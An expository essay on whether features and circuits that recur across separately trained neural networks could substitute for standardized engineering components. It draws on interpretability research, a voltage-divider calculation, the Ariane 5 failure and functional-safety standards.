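# Universality of features and circuits across neural networks as a substitute for standardized components

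## The universality hypothesis and the comparison with engineering parts

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained artificial neural networks develop the same internal features and circuits. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. If the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn about one network carries over to others, perhaps even to networks nobody has trained yet. Engineers can similarly predict how a new amplifier will behave before building it, because someone has already measured the type of transistor it uses and published the results. Neural networks have no such catalogue of parts, but similar parts do recur across them, and it is an open question whether this recurrence could make up for the missing catalogue.

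### Inside a trained network

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the outputs. InceptionV1, an image classifier that appears often in this literature, learned to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog without a programmer writing rules for any of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same point about language models, whose behaviours emerge from training rules that the company designs.

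The seed is the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights and often the order of its data. Changing only the seed produces a different network. Pythia, a family of language models released for research, includes nine seeds at each of four sizes, which makes it convenient for studying differences due to chance alone. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Two separately trained networks differ in at least one of these.

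A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, change with each input. A neuron is a single unit that multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In InceptionV1, this function replaces negative numbers with zero. With incoming activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.4, such a neuron outputs 0.6. If the second weight were −1.4, the sum would be −0.4 and the neuron would output 0. Some neurons have an obvious role. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), one neuron in a small language model fires on verbs of speaking and has its most negative activations on "is" and "are".

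Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each one. That list is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum,

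$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial encoding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention heads and $\text{MLP}_k$ the contribution of its neurons.

An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. The receiving token supplies a query, every available token supplies a key, and the better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies. The simplest example is the head Trott studies, which attends to the token immediately before the current one.

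Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. No single coordinate of the stream has a fixed meaning, so anyone comparing two networks has to account for the fact that they can hold the same information along different axes.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Early researchers hoped to find one feature per neuron, and sometimes did. But InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no sensible property in common. Researchers therefore look for features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share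 neurons.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the sharing. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a list of activations $h$ as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is a large learned dictionary of directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. The standard version trains by minimizing

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

so that it pays once for reconstructing badly and again for using many entries.

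Each dictionary entry is called a latent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes latents from features. It cites one latent that tracked whether a sentence is grammatical more accurately than the official labels of a standard test set. It also cites SAEs that usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests when trained on general text, but had one when trained on chat. Because the dictionary depends partly on the SAE's training data, a latent is only a candidate for something the network itself uses.

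A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually clear example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, a "quote detector" neuron has a positive activation at either kind of opening mark, while a "quote type classifier" neuron has a positive activation at double marks and a negative one at single marks. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, to find the opening mark, and the classifier as its value, to copy the type forward to where the string must close. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

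To show that this was the circuit, Gao and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a part to see what changes. They froze nodes at their average activation over the training text. Performance on the task stayed intact when they froze everything outside the circuit, but was wrecked when they froze only the circuit's few nodes. When they extracted circuits from an ordinary dense model (one with nearly all its weights in use) of similar overall ability, the circuits were roughly sixteen times larger.

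### The hypothesis as Olah and colleagues stated it

The standard statement of universality comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on InceptionV1 and similar image classifiers. *Zoom In* makes three claims, all labeled speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The essay compares these to three claims the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survived and one of which, the third, turned out to be badly wrong.

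Their evidence for the third claim was thin, and they called it anecdotal. They had found two kinds of feature detector in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Curve detectors are neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. Such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365 instead of the usual ImageNet photographs. They suspected that the hypothesis was probably true, but could not tell whether these few simple visual features were typical.

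Olah and colleagues also set a standard of proof that their own evidence did not meet. Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, but highly correlated neurons can detect different features. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies would be highly correlated because both fire on pictures of dogs. They wanted researchers to characterize a feature properly and then show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, forms in many models. For circuits, they also wanted researchers to show the same features over several layers, joined by the same pattern of weights.

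Whether universality holds affects how researchers should spend their time. If it were true in the strongest sense, the essay suggests, they could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society, one at a time, and "hope they stop changing every year." The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned afresh. It holds that even a plain failure of universality would not be completely fatal to the study of circuits.

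*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) takes the universality hypothesis to be that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and warns that a real counterexample could make the search for general principles futile. It adds that if small networks can solve one task with entirely unrelated circuits, a large language model might contain many such circuits for a single task. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which compares five language models trained from scratch, lists stable targets for interpretation as one benefit if universality holds. Reviews such as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which one solution always appears, from a weak form, in which solutions come from a limited family.

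### Parts measured first and parts found afterwards

A periodic table catalogues natural kinds, whereas the parts in an engineer's catalogue are made to match their entries. In *Refinement and standardization of synthetic biological parts and devices*, Canton, Labno and Endy describe the ability to build many-component systems quickly and reliably from libraries of standard interchangeable parts as a hallmark of modern technology. They asked whether living systems are too complex for this approach. A standard component in this sense has a public specification, known behaviour over a stated range and a defined way of connecting to other parts, so an engineer can calculate what an untested assembly will do.

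Training produces a whole neural network first, and researchers look for its parts afterwards, which reverses the order used in engineering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, propose what each one does, and then test the proposal.

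The first of those steps is already contentious, since a network has no obvious boundaries between its parts. The architecture supplies neurons and attention heads, but both can take part in several unrelated jobs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that transformers trained to track several independent quantities stored them in separate parts of the residual stream, but the circuits that updated those quantities did not have to divide up by head in the same way. The analyst must therefore decide, to some extent, where one part of a network ends and the next begins, whereas a transistor is already a distinct part.

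Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can read every weight in a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, and still not understand the network. The user of a transistor is in nearly the opposite position, knowing little about the particular crystal inside the case but enough about how the device behaves to use it.

Parts found afterwards can still support predictions about untried inputs. Gao and colleagues traced a second circuit, which a model uses to decide whether it is closing a flat list or a nested one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would treat a nested list as flat if the list was long enough. This error occurred in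 both the full network and the extracted circuit.

That prediction concerned a network whose circuits the researchers had already traced. The same trick also worked on dense models of similar ability whose circuits they had not traced, a result that is more tempting to generalize from. Elhage and colleagues had hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering might even help anticipate the safety problems of powerful models not yet built. The bracket circuit result supports that hope only with further argument.

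### The argument in four premises

The argument below is an attempt to reconstruct what would have to be true for recurring mechanisms to stand in for standard components. Olah and colleagues do not make this argument, and they draw comparisons with biology and chemistry more than with engineering. Here, a mechanism is any feature, neuron or circuit described by what it does, and recurrence means that the mechanism has been observed in several networks, whatever the cause.

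1. Standard components allow engineers to predict new assemblies because somebody has characterized each type of component once, over a stated range of conditions.
2. Separately trained networks contain mechanisms that researchers can identify as the same.
3. Such a mechanism keeps its characterized behaviour in new surroundings and connects to other parts in a known way.
4. Recurrence in the networks examined so far is good reason to expect the mechanism in networks nobody has examined.

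Therefore, knowledge of recurring mechanisms supports prediction about new networks as knowledge of standard components supports prediction about new assemblies.

Premise 2 is false if the apparent matches between networks are different mechanisms that happen to respond to the same inputs, like the fur detector and the dog detector. Trott shows how much people could disagree about what counts as a match. Two heads might count as the same because they perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training or relate to other heads in the same way, and a pair can meet one of these criteria but not another.

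Premise 3 is false if a mechanism's function depends so heavily on the surrounding weights that a description of it in one network is wrong in another. It is also false if the mechanism's connections fit only the network it was trained in. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) argues for the second possibility. Suppose two networks learn the same task, each with an early stage A that feeds a later stage B. According to the paper, even if one could separate the stages, one could not easily combine A from one network with B from the other, because training has tuned each stage's connecting weights to its partner in the same network.

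Premise 4 is false if the networks examined so far are too few or too similar to represent the ones people want predictions about. Trott treats this as a sampling problem, because interpretability researchers study particular models and hope to generalize to a population, yet nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be.

The premises can fail separately. If only premise 3 fails, a researcher could confidently predict that the next image classifier will contain curve detectors without knowing how the classifier will use them.

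## What makes a part a standard component

An engineer needs to know more about a part than that it will be there. Six conditions define a standard component, though few real parts meet all of them perfectly:

1. The part has a public specification. Anyone can look up an M6 bolt and learn that its nominal diameter is 6 mm and that its standard coarse thread advances 1 mm per turn.
2. The maker holds production within a tolerance. A 1 kΩ resistor with a 1% tolerance has a resistance between 990 and 1,010 ohms.
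3. Somebody has measured the part's behaviour over a rated range, meaning the conditions for which the maker guarantees it. The 7805, a common voltage regulator, delivers about 5 V from any supply between roughly 7 and 20 V. The guarantee does not extend to a 6 V supply.
4. The part has a defined interface, an agreed form for passing signals, forces or data to other parts. Any E27 light bulb screws into any E27 socket and meets the two electrical contacts where it should.
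5. A rule gives the behaviour of an assembly from the behaviour of its parts. A gear with 20 teeth turns a gear with 60 teeth at a third of its own speed, and in a longer train the ratios multiply.
6. An acceptance test can check an individual part before anyone relies on it. Makers of lifting chain pull it to a load well above its working limit before they sell it.

### A voltage divider on paper

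A voltage divider consists of two resistors in series across a supply, an upper one $R_1$ and a lower one $R_2$, and its output is the voltage across $R_2$. Suppose an engineer wants to halve 10 V and has two 1 kΩ resistors with 1% tolerance.

The engineer reads the nominal value from the public specification, and the tolerance puts each resistance between 990 and 1,010 ohms. The interface is a pair of leads, so joining the resistors end to end sends the same current through both. Ohm's law then supplies the rule for the assembly:

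$$V_{\text{out}} = 10 \times \frac{R_2}{R_1 + R_2}.$$

The output rises with $R_2$ and falls with $R_1$. Its lowest possible value therefore occurs when $R_2$ is as small and $R_1$ as large as the tolerance allows, and its highest value when the two are the other way round:

$$10 \times \frac{990}{1010 + 990} = 4.95\ \text{V}, \qquad 10 \times \frac{1010}{990 + 1010} = 5.05\ \text{V}.$$

The calculation assumes that the resistors are working within their rated range. Each gives off about 25 milliwatts of heat, a tenth of what an ordinary quarter-watt resistor can take. The calculation also assumes that each resistor is 1 kΩ. The acceptance test is to measure each one with a meter before soldering, which would catch a resistor that somebody had put back in the wrong drawer.

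Although nobody has built this divider, the bounds hold for every pair of conforming resistors, including pairs not yet manufactured. The engineer does not need to know whether the resistive material is carbon or metal. Accounting for temperature adds only one step. If the data sheet allows a drift of 100 parts per million per degree, a 50-degree change could move each resistance by another 0.5%, widening the bounds to about 4.925 and 5.075 V.

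The result does depend on the divider's surroundings. The supply must be exactly 10 V, and whatever the engineer connects to the output must draw almost no current. A 10 kΩ load across $R_2$ lowers the output of a nominal divider to about 4.76 V, well outside the original interval. But $R_2$ still has the same resistance, and together with the load it acts like one 909 Ω resistor, so the engineer can calculate the new output beforehand with the same rule.

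A designer has to plan for the whole tolerance interval, since the next resistor could fall anywhere in it. The US military specification MIL-R-23016, a page of which appears as Integrated Publishing's *Interchangeability*, requires equipment to reach its specified performance with any components that are within their own limits. Technicians must also be able to swap like assemblies without modifying the equipment or "resorting to selection", which means searching through spares for one that works.

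### Common, interchangeable and reused parts

A part can be common without being standard. A builder in a pine forest can expect to find branches of about the right thickness but can't know what load a given branch will hold. Sawmills deal with the same problem by grading their timber. In one method, a machine bends each board to measure its stiffness and assigns it a grade, which an engineer can use to look up the load to design for.

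A part can be interchangeable without being a standard component. Under MIL-R-23016, interchangeability means that one unit can replace another without modifications; it "does not mean identity". The buyer can judge reordered units against drawings or an earlier model of the equipment, and the earlier model governs if the order does not specify which to use. A factory working only to that clause could copy the old units accurately without anyone having measured how they behave in heat or on a weak power supply. The copies would work in the old equipment, but nobody could calculate how they would behave in a new design.

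Engineers also reuse modules just because they worked last time. A programmer who copies a routine from an old program may understand every line without knowing which inputs its author meant it to handle. The most famous failure of this kind involved a module whose specification had a crucial omission.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) is the official inquiry board's account. The rocket measured its orientation and motion with an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. Engineers had reused the design from Ariane 4 nearly unchanged, particularly the software.

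One piece of that software aligned the unit before launch and did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew would not have to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more if the countdown paused late. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

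During those seconds the software calculated horizontal bias, a quantity that depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory the value never came near that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the conversion failed and the unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required for any such error. The back-up unit, running the same software on the same motion, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

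The inquiry is a good test of the six conditions because the reused part met some of them well. Copies of software are identical, so its tolerance was effectively zero. But this also meant that the back-up had the same design error, which made it useless, because engineers had designed the redundancy to cope with random hardware failures. The two computers also had an agreed electrical connection, and engineers had tested basic communication over it. The agreement evidently did not stop one computer from reading the other's error report as a measurement.

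The clearest failure concerned the rated range. The developers had found seven variables whose conversion could overflow, but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%, because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal bias, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, which also omitted the limits created by the way the software was written. The board wanted a statement of such limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, because one for this unit would have revealed the mismatch.

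The tests had the same omission. Engineers tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but they didn't test it for the new flight path. According to the board, the fault would have shown up if the supplier, or the customer during acceptance testing, had fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals for that path. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. The engineers had planned to include the real ones but changed their minds in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but saw a "definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation for Ariane 5.

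The Ariane 501 accident shows that a part can be identical to one with a good record, fit its new surroundings and still fail because nobody wrote down the range over which that record held, though one accident cannot show that all six conditions are necessary. The corrective measures in *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA's press release on the inquiry, included having equipment teams tell system teams how their units behave normally and in failure, and having system teams tell equipment teams how they intend to use those units in flight.

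### What safety standards ask of a reused part

Safety standards routinely require similar exchanges. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508, 2010) is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both cover random hardware failures and systematic failures, which come from design faults. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for failures but states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. Ariane's overflow was a systematic failure, and no number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have given a failure rate for it on another trajectory.

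Suppliers of microcontrollers and general-purpose software often do not know which car their product will be used in. ISO 26262 lets them develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, explains how this works. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and a target environment, develops the part to meet them, and records the requirements, the environment and any conditions the buyer must meet in a safety manual. The buyer must check that the assumed requirements match those of the actual car and that the car satisfies the conditions. If not, the part is unsuitable unless the buyer adds safety measures. Such a manual for Ariane's reference system would have stated a maximum horizontal velocity during alignment, and somebody on the Ariane 5 project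 would have had to compare it with the planned trajectory.

A general-purpose part usually does more than any one buyer needs. According to ZVEI, ISO 26262 allows the surplus functions if the buyer can ensure that they stay deactivated. Deleting them creates a special version that no longer benefits from the part's use in other projects. Ariane's alignment software was a surplus function that stayed on, and the inquiry board's first recommendation was to switch it off immediately after lift-off.

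These arrangements work less well in practice. The 61508 Association, an industry group, complains in *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2023) that suppliers' safety data come in confusingly different forms and rest on assumptions that may not hold for the buyer's application.

IEC 61508 also lets a buyer argue that a part with a long record is "proven in use", even if nobody developed it to the standard. A 2005 explanation by the IEC, which now appears in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, sets out the requirements. The part's earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the buyer has to show, by analysis and testing, that undiscovered design faults are unlikely enough for the intended safety function. The claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis, and the buyer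 may use only the functions and interfaces that the evidence covers.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for a proven-in-use claim "very demanding". The minimum evidence includes recorded hours of use, a history of firmware revisions, a system for separating safe failures from dangerous ones, and proof that the application is clearly comparable. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that one standard recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment for the two highest safety levels in railway signalling. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) requires a candidate for a proven-in-use argument to have a definition and conditions of use that are identical to those of something already in operation, or that have "a very high degree of commonality"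 with them.

These rules hardly allow for neural networks that are merely similar. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) considers how machine-learning parts could satisfy such standards, and interprets "proven in use" as requiring exactly the same software binary and chip. Two networks trained from different seeds have different weights, so on this reading a long record of use for one is no evidence about the other. The same applies to one network before and after further training.

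Engineers who work with learned systems find this too rigid. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), on self-driving vehicles, treats retraining a model as a change of context, like a move to another city or a change of season. It points out that the standards do not specify how much earlier evidence should count after a change, so people tend to reuse all of it or none. Recurring mechanisms might help. If researchers could show that a retrained network had kept the mechanism responsible for its good record, engineers would have a reason to carry over some of the evidence.

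IEC 61508, the general standard, is being revised. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, but the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected date for a third. The IEC draft rewrites the annex on "proven in use" with new explanations and examples.

### Enforced and discovered sameness

The standards can require an identical part because manufacturers can supply one. Production within a tolerance is the condition that matters most for the comparison with neural networks. A resistor factory measures its output, discards what falls outside the limits and is accountable to its customers if a bad batch gets through. Because of this control, buyers don't have to survey a large number of resistors to know that they are alike, and ten from a reel are a good guide to the next ten thousand.

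Ordinary training has no step that rejects a network because one of its neurons differs from the corresponding neuron in another. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers, though nobody had enforced this similarity. Anyone relying on it in a fifth classifier would first want to know what produced it.

But chemical elements have uniform properties without a manufacturer to enforce them. Pure copper melts at about 1,085 °C whichever mine it came from. Chemists have even predicted the properties of elements that nobody had examined. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to describe an unknown metal with a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the metal, gallium, four years later and first measured its density as 4.7. After Mendeleev suggested purifying the sample, a new measurement gave 5.9.

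This reply shows that a maker is not essential, because prediction requires only that something keeps the instances alike. Physics does this for elements, since the number of protons in an atom fixes how many electrons it has when neutral, and those electrons largely determine its chemistry. Mendeleev made predictions without knowing about protons, so one can sometimes predict from a pattern before understanding its cause. But the pattern also misled him in the early 1900s, when he proposed two elements lighter than hydrogen that do not exist.

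Shared training data, similar architectures and the demands of the task might make mechanisms similar across neural networks. Whether they make mechanisms as uniform as copper, whose properties physics fixes, is an empirical question. Members of many natural kinds vary much more than samples of an element do. Pine trees are a natural kind, for example, but their wood varies so much that a builder cannot rely on a piece that hasn't been graded.

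Even identical parts may behave differently in different surroundings. Carbon conducts electricity well as graphite but hardly at all as diamond, so knowing that a new material contains carbon is not enough to tell whether it will conduct. Similarly, a researcher who finds a mechanism in a new network would need a rule that relates it to the network's behaviour, like Ohm's law for the divider.

Trees are not designed, but engineers can build reliably with timber because boards are graded before use. Researchers could likewise test each new network for a mechanism before relying on it. They would then be relying on the test, and the mechanism's recurrence in earlier networks would mainly help them choose what to test for.

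## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

Suppose head 3 in layer 5 of a language model attends to the previous token. Someone who trains the same architecture from another seed has no reason to expect head 3 in layer 5 of the new model to do the same. The layer number carries some information because layers act in a fixed order, but Trott points out that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary.

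Neurons have the same problem. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons that replace negative sums with zero. Neuron 1 computes $x_1 - x_2$, neuron 2 computes $0.5x_1 + x_2$, and the output is twice neuron 1's activation minus neuron 2's. For the input (3, 1), the activations are 2 and 2.5, so the output is 1.5. If the neurons are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output is still 1.5, but neuron 1's activation is now 2.5. For the input (1, 3), the output is −3.5 in both versions, but neuron 1's activation is 0 before the swap and 3.5 after it.

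*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. For any reordering $\pi$ of a layer's neurons,

$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^\top x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$, $b_j$ and $a_j$ are neuron $j$'s incoming weights, constant term and outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is its simple function. Ten neurons already have 3,628,800 possible orders. With neurons like those in the example, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without affecting the output, so the size of an activation is no better a guide than its location.

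Real networks trained from different seeds also differ in ways that reordering their neurons cannot undo. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in seed and reached nearly the same accuracy. They then asked how closely reordering could align one network's neurons with another's, which required deciding what makes two neurons equivalent.

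### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Trott borrows an approach from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections because no two brains have identical wiring. For networks, Trott proposes five axes of correspondence. This table illustrates the axes with hypothetical claims about heads that attend to the previous token.

| Axis | Example of a claim |
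|---|---|
| Function | Every model examined has a head that attends to the previous token. |
| Position | These heads lie about halfway through the layers. |
| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Relation to other parts | They feed heads in the next layer that search for repeated text. |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy the same region of weight space. |

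In Trott's experiment, previous-token heads appeared at consistent times in training but in less consistent positions. Claims about configuration need particular care because reordering and rotation change the raw weights.

Induction heads are similar across models in several respects. When text repeats, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and helps predict whatever followed it. Trott notes that these heads perform the same function in models of various sizes, develop along similar trajectories, work with a previous-token head and tend to lie at similar relative depths.

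Trott calls function the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary axis, largely accepting the objection that if two heads do the same thing, it hardly matters when they formed or where they are. But the other axes still carry information. Knowing that a circuit forms later in one model than in another is useful, especially if the delay goes with some other difference between the models, and agreement on several axes gives more confidence that a match is genuine.

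That seems right, but the objection also depends on "function" having a clear meaning. Trott identified heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. Two heads could both attend to the previous token while one copies its spelling and the other its part of speech. Whether they have the same function depends on how much of their behaviour we include in the description.

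### Strong and weak universality

The choice of description also separates the two versions of the universality hypothesis. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines the strong version as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak version, models share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock. The networks consistently used one general algorithm, but the versions of its components differed between networks. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

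Weak universality can be an almost empty claim or a very informative one. Bereska and Gavves describe it as convergence on "analogous solutions" that follow common principles, but almost any two networks would qualify under a loose enough idea of analogy. Chughtai and colleagues could make a more specific claim because they had characterized the whole family of circuits available for their task. An engineer with a short, complete list of possible circuits could test which of them a new network uses, but would have little to test for without one.

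### Same output, same algorithm, same parts

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) distinguish four kinds of universality, adapting the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of them, turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Algorithmic universality means that they do so by the same steps. Representational universality means that they hold the same information, such as each token's position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual parts match, for instance that both networks have a neuron that specializes in French. Gurnee and colleagues add that each kind is usually a matter of degree.

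In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that behave similarly but use different procedures to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and check the result and two that use counting to detect duplicates, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would be hard to tell from outputs alone which procedure a network used.

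To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva altered parts of each that did not matter to the task, then measured whether the altered copy was closer to its original or to the other network. Their score is 1 if both are equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the original is always closer. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. Whether a network that sorts upwards has the same mechanism as one that sorts downwards depends on how much detail one cares about. Sun and Toneva therefore define sameness relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and found that definitions without one were absurd.

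They also applied the method to language models that must work out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes discussions of universality for rarely specifying whether they mean features, the roles of neurons, circuits or algorithms. Researchers who mean different things can disagree about whether the same two networks show universality even when they agree on all the facts.

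### Matching neurons and latents

The usual way to compare individual neurons is to run the same inputs through both networks and calculate the correlation between two neurons' activations. For each neuron in one network, researchers find the neuron in the other with the highest correlation. Correlation ignores scale, so two neurons can match even if their activations differ by a constant factor.

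A search for the highest value will always return something, so the researcher needs a null baseline, meaning the score to expect without the kind of match in question. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the second network's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer and repeated the search. They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right),$$

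where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with real neurons and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with mixtures. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 against a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as universal, while admitting that no threshold is principled. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* later used the same cutoff.

Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens, so sampling error is tiny. The baseline instead measures how well arbitrary mixtures of neurons match. For example, a mixture that includes several neurons active on computer code will correlate with a code neuron in another network. Subtracting the baseline shows how much better single neurons match. But it does not rule out the mistake that Olah and colleagues warned about, since a fur detector and a dog detector could still have a high excess correlation.

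For SAE latents, researchers often compare directions instead. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts a match at 0.7 or above and also reports thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. A cosine of 0.7 is unlikely to arise by chance, since among 30,000 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15. But a threshold of 0.7 still allows matched directions to be about 45 degrees apart. The comparison also requires both SAEs to describe the same space, so researchers comparing latents from separately trained networks must align the spaces first or compare activations instead.

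Directions and activations can give contradictory answers. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have a cosine of 1 and never be active on the same input, or a cosine of 0 and always be active together in fixed proportion. They also consider causal similarity, which compares how the network's output changes when one removes each latent. If everything after the latents is linear, then

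$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ measures how far the latents are active together, $d_j$ and $d_k$ are their directions, and $J$ is the transformation that the rest of the network applies. Latents that are never active together have no causal similarity, however well their directions agree. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output if $J$ maps them onto the same direction.

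Matching methods also differ in whether two neurons can share a match. Best-match pairing gives each neuron its closest counterpart, even if another neuron has the same one, while one-to-one pairing uses each counterpart only once. Li and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for most neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. In their hypothetical example, one network uses six filters for human faces and another uses five to cover the same range of faces. One-to-one pairing then leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks represent the same faces. The choice may matter less in SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the two methods matched nearly the same set of latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

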